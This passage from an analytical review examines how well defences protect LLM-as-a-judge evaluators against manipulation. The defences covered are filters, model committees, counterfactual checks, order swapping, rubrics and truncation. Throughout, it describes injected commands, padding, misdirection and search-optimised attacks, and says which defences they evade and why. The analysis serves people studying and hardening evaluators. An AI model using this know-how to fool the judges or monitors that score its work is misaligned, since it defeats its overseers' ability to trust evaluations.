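| Search-based | 58.4% | 63.7% | 67.5% | 42.1% | 25.1% |

The stack let through 14 to 17 percentage points fewer attacks than its best single defence, but far more than it would have if its defences failed independently, and three times as many for the plain command. Which defence was best also depended on the attack. Someone who tested only plain commands would pick the instruction filter, which misses more of the other three attacks than the perplexity check does.

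If one flag is enough to stop an answer, adding a filter can never let more attacks through, so it is not surprising that the combination beat its best member. Maloyan and Namiot don't state their rule for combining flags, but the rates fit a one-flag rule. On the search-based attack, the three filters raised only about 110 flags per 100 attacks, so at most 55 attacks could have received two. A rule that required two flags would have missed at least 45% of attacks, slightly more than the 42.1% they measured.

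### Why the filters overlap

The filters' protection can't be added in percentage points. Separately, they caught 54.7%, 67.9% and 60.2% of plain commands, which sums to 183%, so they must have caught many of the same attacks. Even for the search-based attack, the sum is 110%, so adding the rates would predict an evasion rate of minus 10%. Adding on the log-odds scale doesn't work either, because the undefended evasion rate is 100%, which has infinite odds.

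If the filters' misses were independent, the perplexity check and the classifier would together have missed 18% of the plain commands that got past the instruction filter, but they missed 58%. For the search-based attack, the instruction filter and the classifier would together have missed 43% of what got past the perplexity check, but they missed 72%.

The likely reason is that all three filters react to odd surface features, such as unusual word statistics, stock phrases or strange formatting. An attack written as fluent assessment prose has few of these, so if it gets past one filter, it is more likely to get past the others. As a rough model, suppose some attacks are invisible to all three filters, and the filters catch the rest independently. The measured rates then imply that about 17% of plain commands, 21% of word-flooding attacks, 32% of misdirection attacks and 38% of search-based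 attacks are invisible to all three, and adding more filters of the same kind would miss them too.

Pooling results across tasks may account for part of the overlap. Suppose two filters each miss 20% of attacks on one task and 80% on another, and act independently within each task. Each misses 50% overall, so independence predicts that the pair misses 25%. But the pair misses 4% on the first task and 64% on the second, or 34% on average. Maloyan and Namiot publish only pooled evasion rates, so readers can't tell from them how much of the shortfall comes from pooling.

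Neither explanation requires one filter to change how another works. That could have happened in one way, though, because the instruction filter can delete the passages it flags. If it removed the obvious part of an attack and passed on the rest, the other two filters would receive more normal-looking text. Whether the filters ran in sequence isn't stated.

In all four rows, the measured rate falls almost exactly halfway between the independence prediction and the best single filter's rate. This pattern comes from one experiment with one set of filters, but it would be a useful rule of thumb if it held elsewhere.

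### False alarms, tuning and a repeated figure

Maloyan and Namiot do not report how often the filters flag clean inputs, and this is the most serious gap in the filter results. Flagging 55% of all texts at random would match the perplexity check's evasion rate on plain commands. The thresholds make false alarms quite plausible, because GPT-2 can easily assign high perplexity to program code and technical notation, and one of the four tasks is code review. Stacking the filters makes this worse. If each filter independently flagged 10% of honest answers, the stack would flag 27%.

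The instruction filter's results are also puzzling. The appendix gives the filter's rules and an example of each attack, and every example contains wording that at least one rule should match. Yet between a third and two thirds of the attacks got past the filter. The attacks used in the test may have varied more than the examples, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

The search-based attack was partly adaptive. It rated each candidate text with a weight of 0.8 on the change in the judge's score and 0.2 on avoiding detection, which it estimated from perplexity and keywords. The attack was therefore tuned against rough versions of two of the filters, but not against the classifier. This tuning seems to have helped little against those two filters in particular, because evasion rose by similar amounts against all three. Compared with misdirection, it rose by about six points against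 the perplexity check, five against the instruction filter and six against the classifier. An attacker who optimised against the actual stack, with more weight on evasion, might well exceed 42.1%.

That figure appears again in Maloyan's 2026 thesis, which Namiot supervised, but the table is marked as adapted from the 2025 results, so it isn't a replication. Maloyan does correct the interval around 42.1% from ±3.7 to ±6.8 points, which is about right for 200 observations. Even with intervals that wide, the shortfall from what independent defences would achieve is too large to be chance.

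The thesis also reports that a three-layer defence for a model guarding a secret reduced the attack success rate from about 90% to 15–25%. It gives no rates for the individual layers, so the result can't show whether their protection adds up.

### Committees of different models

*Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* also reports results for committees, which took the majority verdict, or the median when the judges gave scores. The complete committee results include three-model committees with the same architecture and three-model committees with mixed architectures. The first row below is the plain average of the five judges' individual attack success rates.

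| Judge or committee | Plain command | Word flooding | Misdirection | Search-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average single judge | 49.3% | 41.1% | 52.5% | 58.6% |
| 3 models, same architecture | 38.5% | 32.7% | 42.3% | 47.6% |
| 3 models, mixed | 29.3% | 24.8% | 35.2% | 39.4% |
| 5 models, mixed | 18.7% | 15.3% | 22.5% | 26.8% |
| 7 models, mixed | 12.4% | 10.2% | 15.8% | 19.3% |

Mixing architectures lowered attack success by seven to nine points at the same committee size. The drop may be due to diversity, or the mixed committee may have had better models. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus resisted every attack better than the three open judges did, and Maloyan and Namiot don't list which models were on each committee. The paper and its appendix name seven models, no three of them from one family, so it is unclear which models made up the same-architecture committee.

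Committees needed at least 60% agreement to reach a decision. Two of three votes and three of five meet that threshold, but four of seven is 57%, so an attack on the largest committee had to win five votes. Some of the improvement from five models to seven may therefore come from the larger majority required. That requirement would also leave more honest answers without a verdict, and the paper doesn't report any committee's accuracy in the absence of attacks.

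Maloyan and Namiot conclude that committees of five to seven models clearly outperform the other defences. But the figures for filters and committees aren't directly comparable, because the filter results count attacks that went undetected and the committee results count attacks that changed the outcome. The thesis puts both in one column headed "attack success rate", which hides this difference. An undetected attack may still fail to fool the judge. If undetected attacks fool the average judge as often as attacks in general do, the filters would leave success rates of about 9%, 9%, 19% and 25%, in the order of the table. The seven-model committee does better than this on the last two attacks and slightly worse on the first two, and it costs much more to run.

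The "all combined" row almost certainly doesn't include a committee. Maloyan and Namiot describe the committee separately from the three filters, report it with a different measure, and list its results apart from that row. They recommend using filters and committees together, but didn't test all three filters with a seven-model committee. If the filters and committee protected independently, the search-based attack would succeed against this combination about 8% of the time.

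### A committee that does better than its votes should allow

If the five-model committee consisted of the five judges in the main experiment, and the search-based attack succeeded against each independently at that judge's own rate, it would succeed against a majority 66% of the time. The measured rate for the committee is 26.8%. Maloyan concedes that the jury theorem can't explain this result, since the open judges are more likely than not to fail under this attack. He suggests that an attack tuned on one model transfers only partly to the others.

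Published transfer rates allow a rough check. Search-based attacks that had fooled one open judge fooled other open judges 58.3% of the time and the two proprietary judges 35.2% of the time. If the other four members fail independently at these rates, and only attacks that fool their original target can fool the committee, then attacks tuned on an open judge would fool the committee about 44% of the time, and attacks tuned on a proprietary judge about 29%. Partial transfer could therefore explain much of the result, depending on which judge the attacks were tuned on.

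The plain command is a cleaner test because nobody tunes it to a particular judge. Overall it fooled open judges 61.4% of the time, but when it had already fooled GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus, it fooled an open judge only 45.3% of the time. This is odd because attacks succeed more on some tasks than on others (63.4% for one human-preference task and 38.9% for code review, with plain commands), which alone should make judges tend to fail together. In this experiment their weaknesses look independent or even opposed, which is ideal for a committee and unlike what other researchers find for ordinary mistakes.

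### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to some 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% for random choice among the wrong options. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models with the same developer or architecture agreed more often on wrong answers, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

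Later measurements in other fields also found that models tend to make similar errors. In a legal benchmark, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini over 568 questions. It cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

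To express what shared errors cost a committee, researchers borrow a formula from survey statistics. With *k* judges and an average correlation *r* between their errors, the effective number of independent judges is

*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

The result is *k* with no correlation and 1 with perfect correlation. As *k* grows, the result approaches 1 ÷ *r*, so a correlation of 0.4 limits any committee to 2.5 effective votes.

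Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a correlation of 0.39 among nine judges from seven model families, which made their nine votes equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. If the judges had voted independently, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. On two further datasets, the best judge beat the committee by 6.5 and 2.5 points. All nine judges were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

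Some of Kohli's "errors" may be reasonable readings, because the correct label was the majority view of 100 people and a third of the items came from those on which people disagreed most. But on a more ordinary task, choosing the better of two answers, the nine judges were again worth about two votes. In the Colombian benchmark, fifteen models voting together scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one of them was right on 98.4% of the questions.

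The newest judges also tend to make errors on the same items. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies. Each was right on 91% to 93% of 400 answer pairs. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The errors of ten weaker judges, built from five open models with two prompts each, had a correlation of only about 0.2.

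Mixing strong and weak judges reduces the overlap. The correlation between a frontier judge and an open one was 0.07, and adding five open judges to six frontier ones doubled the effective number of votes from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed committee wasn't always more accurate, though. It was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges alone. On a second dataset, where the frontier judges were much less accurate, the mixed committee did better, at 71.3% to their 68.0%. The effective number describes how much information the votes carry about an average, and Hossain and colleagues warn that it doesn't predict a majority's accuracy.

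All of these measurements use inputs that contain no attack. Models may share gaps in knowledge but differ in how readily they obey a command hidden in an answer, since developers train against such commands in different ways. That would reconcile the two bodies of evidence. But the favourable result comes from a single experiment with judges from 2023 to 2025, and its report omits some details and the accuracy on clean inputs. An evaluator shouldn't expect a committee of current models to match that result without measuring how often one attack fools several members.

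### A second check that fails differently

The three filters share blind spots because they look for similar signs. Liu, Kondo and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Evaluation for Blind Attack Detection in LLM-based Evaluation Systems*, instead designed a second check to catch what gets past the first. The judge compares the candidate answer with the correct reference, as usual, and then with a deliberately false one, such as the name of an unrelated animal when the correct answer is a band. An honest answer should get a yes and then a no. An answer that gets a yes both times was accepted regardless of the reference, so the system rejects it as an attack.

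Liu and colleagues call an attack blind if the judge's verdict doesn't depend on the reference. Suppose such an attack gets a yes with probability *p* in each check, independently. It gets past the pair of checks only if the first returns yes and the second returns no, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*). An attack that gets a yes 99% of the time in each check therefore gets past the pair about 1% of the time. The attacker does best when *p* is one half, which gives a 25% success rate. If the judge had to reject three different false references, the attacker's maximum success rate would be about 10.5%.

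The experiment used 600 questions from six datasets. Each question came with a correct answer, a wrong answer and an attack, which was a reworded version of the question submitted as the answer.

| Judge | Attacks accepted: one check → both | Correct answers accepted: one check → both |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 99.8% → 0.2% | 98.5% → 98.5% |
| GPT-4o | 95.8% → 0.3% | 97.8% → 94.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.2% → 0.2% | 97.7% → 95.2% |
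| Gemma-12B | 80.2% → 2.5% | 97.5% → 92.5% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 61.8% → 21.2% | 90.2% → 87.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 77.7% → 44.2% | 89.0% → 75.7% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 87.2% → 5.5% | 89.3% → 20.2% |

For the three strongest judges, the second check stopped nearly every attack and lowered the share of correct answers accepted by at most about three percentage points. With LLaMA-3.1-8B, attack success fell to 5.5%, but the two checks together rejected four in five correct answers.

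These results somewhat overstate how well the method works. The ordinary prompt tells the judge to answer yes if the submission "aligns with the question", which a reworded question does. The strongest judges may have accepted almost every attack because they followed that instruction, and a better prompt might have stopped many attacks without a second check. The second prompt explicitly requires a yes for any rephrasing of the question, so the judge is partly recognising an attack that the prompt names, and the test provides little evidence about attacks it doesn't name. That requirement also explains how Mistral-7B could exceed the 25% limit, which assumes that both checks treat an attack the same way.

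Liu and colleagues left injected commands out of their main test because they had found modern models fairly resistant to them in early trials. They give no figures, and Maloyan and Namiot's plain command fooled even GPT-4 32% of the time, so it remains unclear whether this defence stops injected commands. In principle, the second check should catch a command that forces a yes regardless of the reference.

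Contentless answers could be harder to catch. If a judge accepts them because it solves the question itself and compares its own solution with the reference, it would accept them with the true reference and reject them with a false one. An honest answer gives the same results, so the pair of checks would accept the contentless one too.

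## Reasoning, a rubric and order swapping combined in one judge

Order swapping has a judge compare the same two answers again in the opposite order. This defence targets position bias, the tendency to prefer an answer because of its place in the prompt. In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues studied this bias in 15 judges over more than 150,000 evaluations. They measured separately whether a judge repeats its verdict on an identical prompt and whether it keeps its verdict when the answers are swapped. A judge whose verdicts vary on an identical prompt can also change its verdict after a swap, even without position bias.

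A rubric is a fixed list of criteria, such as accuracy and completeness, that the judge has to score. Scoring them is meant to reduce the influence of an answer's length or formatting on the judge's verdict.

Soumik (2026) tested order swapping, a rubric and chain-of-thought judging one at a time and then all together in *Judging the Judges* (a separate study with the same main title). The judges were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3-70B, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each judge read a question and two answers, then returned A, B or tie.

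The rubric had five criteria, each scored from 1 to 5, but the judge gave its verdict separately, and the verdict didn't have to match the scores. The undefended prompt already asked for some reasoning, and the chain-of-thought prompt differed only in requiring more, in the form of a step-by-step analysis. With order swapping, a verdict stood if both calls agreed and became a tie if they didn't. The stack put the rubric and the step-by-step analysis into a single prompt and ran that prompt in both orders.

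Soumik used 400 answer pairs from MT-Bench, a benchmark with human preference labels, and 200 from LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better but the other has superficial appeal. LLMBar's misleading answers were prepared in advance, so although the benchmark is called adversarial, no attacker responds to the judge or its defences. The experiment therefore measures accuracy and bias, and provides only indirect evidence about attack success.

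### Gains that roughly add on MT-Bench

The table gives each judge's agreement with the human labels, then the change in percentage points from each defence. GPT-4o's figures are approximate because a few of its verdicts are missing.

| Judge | No defence | Swapping | Rubric | Reasoning | Sum of the three | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | +0.7 | +2.0 | +7.3 | +10.0 | +11.5 |
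| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | +4.7 | +2.0 | +2.0 | +8.7 | +7.5 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0% | +3.0 | +2.2 | +1.0 | +6.2 | +4.5 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | +2.0 | −1.0 | +0.4 | +1.4 | +0.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | +0.8 | 0.0 | +0.2 | +1.0 | −0.5 |

For every judge, the gain from combining the three defences is within two points of the sum of their separate gains. A gain measured on 400 pairs is uncertain by about four or five points either way, and the difference between the combined gain and the sum is probably more uncertain. The results are therefore consistent with the gains adding up, but also with a moderate interaction in either direction. The choice of scale makes little difference because the gains are small. For the three judges with the largest gains, the independence and log-odds predictions, applied to error rates, are within a point of the sum.

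Combining the three defences beat the best single defence by about four points for Claude, three for Flash and one and a half for Llama. For GPT-4o and Gemini Pro, the combination did about a point worse than order swapping alone. None of these differences is large enough to be convincing by itself.

*An Empirical Investigation of Practical LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques on RewardBench 2*, by Lail (2026) of the company Composo AI, reports a similar result for a newer judge, GPT-5.4. Adding criteria written for each task raised accuracy by 3.0 points from a baseline of 71.7%. Ensemble scoring, which combines several scores at five times the cost, raised it by 9.8 points. Using both raised it by 11.9 points, to 83.6%.

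Adding the two gains in percentage points predicts an accuracy of 84.5%. If the defences work independently, the predicted accuracy is 83.5%, since the criteria left 89% of the original errors and the ensemble left 65%. The pair beat the ensemble alone by 2.1 points. This is a cleaner test than Soumik's because it includes all four combinations of the two defences, but like Soumik's, it measures accuracy on a benchmark rather than resistance to attack.

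### The same stack on LLMBar

On LLMBar, the stack was less accurate than chain-of-thought judging alone for all five judges.

| Judge | Reasoning alone | Stack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87.0% | 78.0% | −9.0 |
| GPT-4o | 76.4% | 65.3% | −11.1 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 70.5% | 53.5% | −17.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.5% | 76.5% | −7.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.0% | 81.0% | −2.0 |

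Flash's two points could easily be chance, but the gaps for Claude, GPT-4o and Llama are too large to dismiss that way.

A combination of defences can score below its best member even without any interaction between them, because one defence may be harmful by itself, as order swapping was when it lowered accuracy on LLMBar. Suppose reasoning adds 8 points and swapping removes 10. If the effects add exactly, the pair scores 2 points below the undefended judge and 10 below reasoning alone. An evaluator who knew only that the effects add could still deploy the wrong combination.

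Swapping could hardly have helped on LLMBar, given how Soumik scored it. Each LLMBar pair has a better answer, so a tie always counts as wrong. Swapping gives a tie when its two calls disagree, so it is right only when both calls are right, and it can never be right more often than its first call alone.

Consider an invented judge that picks the better answer in both orders for 70% of pairs, the worse answer in both orders for 10%, and changes its mind for the other 20%. If its changes are evenly balanced, a single call is right 80% of the time. With swapping, the judge's measured accuracy depends on how the evaluator treats ties:

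| Treatment of ties | Accuracy with swapping |
|---|---|
| Count them as errors | 70% |
| Give them half credit | 80% |
| Leave them out | 87.5% |

Soumik counts a tie as an error unless the human label is also a tie, arguing that half credit would inflate agreement and that systems using judges need a definite verdict. That is reasonable for ranking models on a leaderboard, but an evaluator who can send ties to a person may prefer a judge that returns a tie when uncertain.

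The choice of measure matters even more for security, because the attacker has to win in both orders and a tie doesn't count as a success. In the invented example, the worse answer wins 20% of the time with one call and 10% with two, so the same defence halves the attack success rate while lowering accuracy by 10 points. Soumik's accuracy figures for LLMBar don't separate ties from verdicts for the misleading answer, so the stack may have scored lower than reasoning alone on accuracy while choosing the misleading answer less often.

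*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) avoids part of this difficulty by reporting consistency for position bias, though it reports accuracy for the other biases it tests. Consistency is the share of pairs on which the judge gives the same result in both orders, so it shows how often the orders disagree, but a judge can be consistently wrong.

The rubric might also have contributed to the losses on LLMBar, but Soumik did not report the merged prompt's accuracy in a single order. The MT-Bench results suggest that disagreements between the two orders could explain the losses on their own. The stack returned ties on 12.5% to 21% of MT-Bench pairs, depending on the judge, and each judge's loss on LLMBar is smaller than its tie rate on MT-Bench.

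### Where the ties come from

Returning ties hurts a judge's results much less on MT-Bench, because 97 of the 400 human labels are ties. A judge that never returned a tie could agree with at most 76% of the labels. Four of the five undefended judges returned 17 ties or fewer, so swapping improved their results by adding some of the missing ties.

Apart from random differences between runs, swapping can improve agreement under this rule only by turning a verdict into a tie when the human label is also a tie. It never changes an A to a B, and it lowers agreement when it turns a correct verdict into a tie. The proportion of tied labels therefore largely determines whether swapping appears to help, much as the 50% line determines whether voting helps.

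Soumik explains that a stronger prompt might change this effect by making the judge's verdicts more stable, so the two orders agree more often and fewer pairs fall back to a tie. Claude returned ties on 32.8% of pairs with the plain prompt and swapping, and on 12.5% with the full stack. This would be a real interaction with a clear mechanism, since reasoning would reduce the number of ties that swapping causes.

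The counts for all five judges don't support the explanation very well.

| Judge | No defence | Swapping alone | Reasoning alone | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98 | 131 | 14 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17 | 51 | 19 | 65 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 14 | 67 | 16 | 80 |
| GPT-4o | 14 | 83 | 42 | 83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12 | 54 | 12 | 62 |

Only Claude returned fewer ties with the stack than with swapping alone. GPT-4o returned the same number and the other three returned more. Claude's ties probably fell because reasoning led it to call fewer ties itself, as reasoning alone cut them from 98 to 14. Swapping added 33 ties to the plain prompt, and the stack had 36 more than reasoning alone, so the two orders apparently disagreed about as often with the stack as with the plain prompt.

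For Flash, Llama and Gemini Pro, the corresponding increase was 8 to 12 ties larger with the stack than with the plain prompt, which suggests slightly more disagreement. GPT-4o is the exception, with 69 extra ties from swapping alone and 41 from the stack. The comparison is inexact because the stack's prompt contains a rubric as well as reasoning, and nobody has published how many ties that prompt produces in a single order. If the prompt itself led Claude to call more than 14 ties, swapping added fewer than 36.

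In the table, the defences seem to interact differently for Claude. Without them, Claude called about as many ties as people did but agreed with people on only 58% of pairs, so many of its ties were probably on the wrong pairs. Reasoning replaced most of those ties with definite verdicts. Swapping could then restore ties on the pairs where Claude's verdict changed with the order, which are more likely to be pairs that people also found hard to separate. This would explain why swapping gained almost nothing on its own, but all three defences together still beat reasoning alone by four points. It remains a guess until somebody checks which pairs the new ties fell on. The rubric could also account for part of the four points.

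The counts also qualify Soumik's finding that position bias is now negligible. When both answers were identical, the judges showed almost no preference for either position. But on pairs of different answers, swapping produced between 33 and 69 additional ties per judge. A judge can have no overall preference for either position and still change its verdict on close pairs when their order is swapped. Some of those changes may be random rather than caused by order, since the judges ran at a temperature of 0.1 and could give different verdicts on repeated runs. Shi and colleagues' two measures would separate the effect of order from this random variation.

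### Better agreement with a stronger preference for length

Soumik also built pairs of answers that differ in one superficial feature, so an unbiased judge should call a tie. The largest bias was for formatting. Four of the undefended judges chose an answer with headings and lists over the same content in plain prose between 73% and 97% of the time. Two human readers, on a sample of 30 pairs, chose the formatted answer only 57% of the time.

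Fifty other pairs each contained a short answer and an expanded one, averaging 64 and 178 words. These pairs come closest to a padding attack. The score below is the share of pairs where the judge preferred the longer answer, minus the share where it preferred the shorter one. An unbiased judge would score zero.

| Judge | No defence | Reasoning alone | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |
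| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |

With the defences combined, four of the five judges moved toward the longer answer. For GPT-4o, nearly all of the change appeared with reasoning alone. Soumik suggests that more elaborate prompts make the judge see the longer answer as more thorough. This seems likely, because completeness is one of the rubric's criteria.

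Changes of about 0.1 on 50 pairs could easily be due to chance, and even the larger changes for Claude and GPT-4o need to be replicated. Some expansions may also have added useful detail, which would partly justify preferring them. When Soumik instead cut good answers short, the judges nearly always preferred the complete version. Still, Claude's large gain on MT-Bench came with a shift from preferring short answers to preferring long ones, which would make it easier to fool with padding.

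### How many effects survive

Soumik made 20 comparisons with the undefended judges, four for each judge. Even if no defence worked, one of the 20 would on average appear significant at the 5% level. The Holm–Bonferroni correction guards against such false positives. It ranks the results by p-value, the probability of a result at least that extreme if the defence had no effect. The smallest p-value must be below 0.05 divided by 20, the next below 0.05 divided by 19, and so on until one fails.

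The paper reports three surviving effects in one place and two in another, and its figures support both counts because it uses two tests. McNemar's test uses only pairs where one version of the judge was right and the other wrong. Under this test, the stack's gains for Claude and Flash survive, but Claude's gain from reasoning does not, because its p-value of 0.004 is above its threshold of about 0.0028. A regression that models all five versions of a judge together gives that gain a p-value of 0.0009, so it survives too, which brings the total to three. Llama's gain from the stack survives neither test.

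Every test compares a defence with no defence, and none compares the combined defences with the most effective one alone. This limitation matters more than the difference between two and three.

Another reason for caution is that the verdicts for the same 400 MT-Bench pairs changed when Soumik revised the paper after review. In the earlier version, Flash gained about one point from the stack, less than the two and a half it gained from either swapping or reasoning alone. In the revised version, it gained 7.5 points from the stack, making Flash with the stack the best configuration in the study. Gemini Pro's gain from swapping fell from about 4.6 points to 0.8, while Claude's results barely changed.

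Soumik warns that some of the model names he used can refer to different versions of a model over time, which may account for part of this. An interaction estimate for Flash based on the earlier figures would have shown a large shortfall, while the later figures show rough additivity. The confidence intervals don't cover this instability, because they are calculated with the judge's verdicts held fixed and reflect only the variation from which pairs were sampled.

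### The missing combinations

Three defences, each on or off, give eight combinations. Soumik reports five: none, each defence alone, and all three together. The missing ones are swapping with a rubric, swapping with reasoning, and a rubric with reasoning. Soumik calls the design factorial because it crosses strategies with judges and benchmarks, but it doesn't cross the defences with one another.

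Without the pairs, the comparison between the stack and the sum gives only a total. Let *S* be the stack's gain and let *g*₁, *g*₂ and *g*₃ be the separate gains. Then

*S* − (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + *g*₃) = *I*₁₂ + *I*₁₃ + *I*₂₃ + *I*₁₂₃.

The first three terms on the right are the interactions within each pair of defences. The last is the interaction that appears only when all three are present. A total near zero could mean that all four terms are near zero, or that a rubric and reasoning overlap by five points while reasoning makes swapping five points more useful. The difference affects which defences to use, because in the second case an evaluator might drop the rubric and lose nothing.

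The printed results also omit four strategies that Soumik ran: a vote among three calls to the same model at different temperatures, a committee of models from different providers, a version that used reference answers, and a fuller combination of defences. The appendix meant to report the last three contains only a heading. Soumik says the individual verdicts for all nine strategies are public, so other researchers could fill several of these gaps without running a judge again.

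The simplest reanalysis would compare the stack with its best single defence on the same pairs. Counting the pairs that only one of them gets right, separately for each, would test the difference directly for every judge. Resampling the 400 pairs many times and recalculating the gap between the stack and the sum each time would give an interval for the total interaction. This works better than combining the published intervals because all the defences were tested on the same pairs and their errors overlap.

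The stack's two calls may also have been stored separately. If so, the call in the original order supplies one of the missing combinations, a judge with a rubric and reasoning but no swapping. It would show how much accuracy on LLMBar was lost to the merged prompt and how much to swapping. Having both calls would also settle the question about ties, by separating those the judge called from those that arose because its two verdicts disagreed. The other two missing pairs would still need new runs, because Soumik tested the rubric alone and reasoning alone in only one order.

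Flash's results are a reason to use the stack's own call for this comparison rather than an earlier run with a similar prompt. If swapping had reused the undefended verdicts as its first call, the only changes would be new ties. Flash had 34 more ties with swapping, but 43 of its verdicts changed between right and wrong, so at least nine changes must have come from asking the judge again. A comparison between separate runs would attribute those changes to the defence.

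## Cutting answers short before they are judged

Truncation gives the judge only part of the answer, whereas all three defences in Soumik's stack give it the complete answer. Truncation can remove an attack entirely, but it can also remove the part of an honest answer that mattered, depending largely on what the evaluator keeps.

### Which part to keep

The simplest rule is a length cap, which removes everything in an answer past a set limit. Another rule keeps a fixed share of every answer, such as the first 40%. A third keeps only the final answer, such as the number at the end of a worked solution.

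The entries below follow from how each rule works and aren't measurements.

| Attack | Length cap | First 40% | Final answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding after a real answer | Removes what lies past the limit | Removes only part of it | Removes it |
| Command at the end | Removes it only from long answers | Removes it unless filler follows | Removes it if the rule accepts only a number or formula |
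| Command at the start | Leaves it | Leaves it | Removes it on the same condition |
| Contentless answer | Leaves it | Leaves some or all of it | Can reject it because it has no result |
| Right result, faulty working | Leaves most of it | Leaves some of it | Hides the fault from the judge |

Under a 300-word cap, an attacker who uses half the words for manipulation has 150 left for the answer. This weakens attacks that depend on a decent answer, but a command to the judge can work without one.

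Keeping a fixed share of each answer is a poor way to truncate because it rewards padding, which is what truncation is best at stopping. Suppose the rule keeps the first 40% and the attack text ends at word 120. If the answer stops there, the judge reads only the first 48 words. If the attacker adds filler after the attack until the answer is 300 words long, the judge reads the first 120 words, which include the whole attack.

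Keeping only the final answer is the one variant that can deal with contentless answers. If the system finds no result to extract, it can mark the answer wrong without using the judge. This protection disappears if the system passes on the whole text whenever extraction fails. The method also suits only questions with a short, recognisable result, which excludes translations and essays. It is useless when the working matters. The poisoned solutions in the experiment by Blagoev and colleagues had correct final results, so a judge shown only those results would have had no reason to reject any of them.

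### What RobustJudge tested

*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* presents RobustJudge, a framework for running many attacks against many judges. Eight of its 15 attacks are hand-written. Most of these inject instructions, but one is an empty answer and another adds a long irrelevant suffix. An automated search produces the other seven. The judges include GPT-4o, general-purpose open models, open models trained to judge, and a commercial service from Alibaba. The eight tasks have only 20 to 30 examples each, so one example can move a result by three to five percentage points.

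None of the defences truncates answers, but two of the attacks show where truncation might matter. When five open judges scored translations, the long suffix succeeded between 30% and 100% of the time, and the empty answer between 87% and 100%. A length cap could remove much of the suffix but would not affect the empty answer. Both attacks worked less well when the judge compared two answers. Against Llama-3.3-70B, they almost always succeeded when it scored answers and never when it compared them, so for that judge, comparison stopped the long suffix as completely as any cap could have.

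The RobustJudge team names retokenisation as one of the two most effective defences. It splits words into unusual pieces to disrupt attacks that depend on exact wording. In an earlier version of the paper, it lowered average attack success on the main test judge, Openchat-3.5, from about 59% to 17%. Putting markers around the answer, repeating the task, and warning the judge about manipulation all left the rate between 61% and 63%. Even with retokenisation, the empty answer succeeded 90% of the time, and a combination of several hand-written attacks always succeeded.

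That ranking is shaky because it depends on a questionable correction for changes in the quality of the text. An attack counts as successful if it raises the judge's score by any amount after this correction. For undefended Openchat-3.5, the correction is about 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1 for all 15 attacks, although an empty answer and a lightly edited one can't have changed the quality by the same amount. Without the correction, the scores of attacked answers rose by 0.07 on average under retokenisation and fell by at least 0.20 under each of the other three defences, which would make retokenisation the worst of the four.

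The other recommended defence asks a language model whether an answer is trying to interfere with the evaluation. It flagged 65% of attacks and, judging by its published accuracy and precision, a third of the honest answers. The perplexity check did worse, flagging 53% of attacks and 57% of honest answers. Maloyan and Namiot used different thresholds and texts, but this result suggests that the false-alarm rate they did not report could be very high.

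The perplexity check also missed every answer with a long suffix, as did a version that examined the text one window at a time, perhaps because the filler was repetitive and easy to predict. A length limit would have caught these answers. Truncation and a perplexity check might therefore overlap much less than the three filters did, but the pair would still raise too many false alarms to be worth using in this form.

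Changing the judge's instructions made a larger difference than most of the defences. The team tried three widely used prompt templates on translations. Averaged over three attacks, the success rate against Llama-3.1-8B was 1% with the Arena-Hard template and 43% with another. For a single attack, it ranged from 0% to 73%. No template was safest for every judge, and attacks on Mistral-7B had their highest average success rate, 62%, with Arena-Hard.

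The team then searched for a better template, changing one component at a time. The resulting template has the judge write its own answer first and explain its preference before stating it. Average attack success on Mistral-7B fell to 17.5%, well below the rate with any of the three existing templates. On Openchat-3.5, the judge used for the search, 6.1% of attacks succeeded with the new template, but only 2.1% did with Arena-Hard. The paper's text gives the Arena-Hard figure as 20.08%, which doesn't match the individual results in its table. With differences this large, a test of truncation under one template may be a poor guide to its effect under another.

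### The padding attack on Alibaba's judge

Alibaba's PAI-Judge service returns an overall score and subscores for qualities such as accuracy and fluency. In the earlier version of the RobustJudge paper, every hand-written attack listed, including the long suffix, left the overall score at 2.0. Content that a search had optimised to raise the score also had little effect on its own. But when the team added the long suffix to the optimised content, the overall score rose to 8.0 and the average subscore to 9.5.

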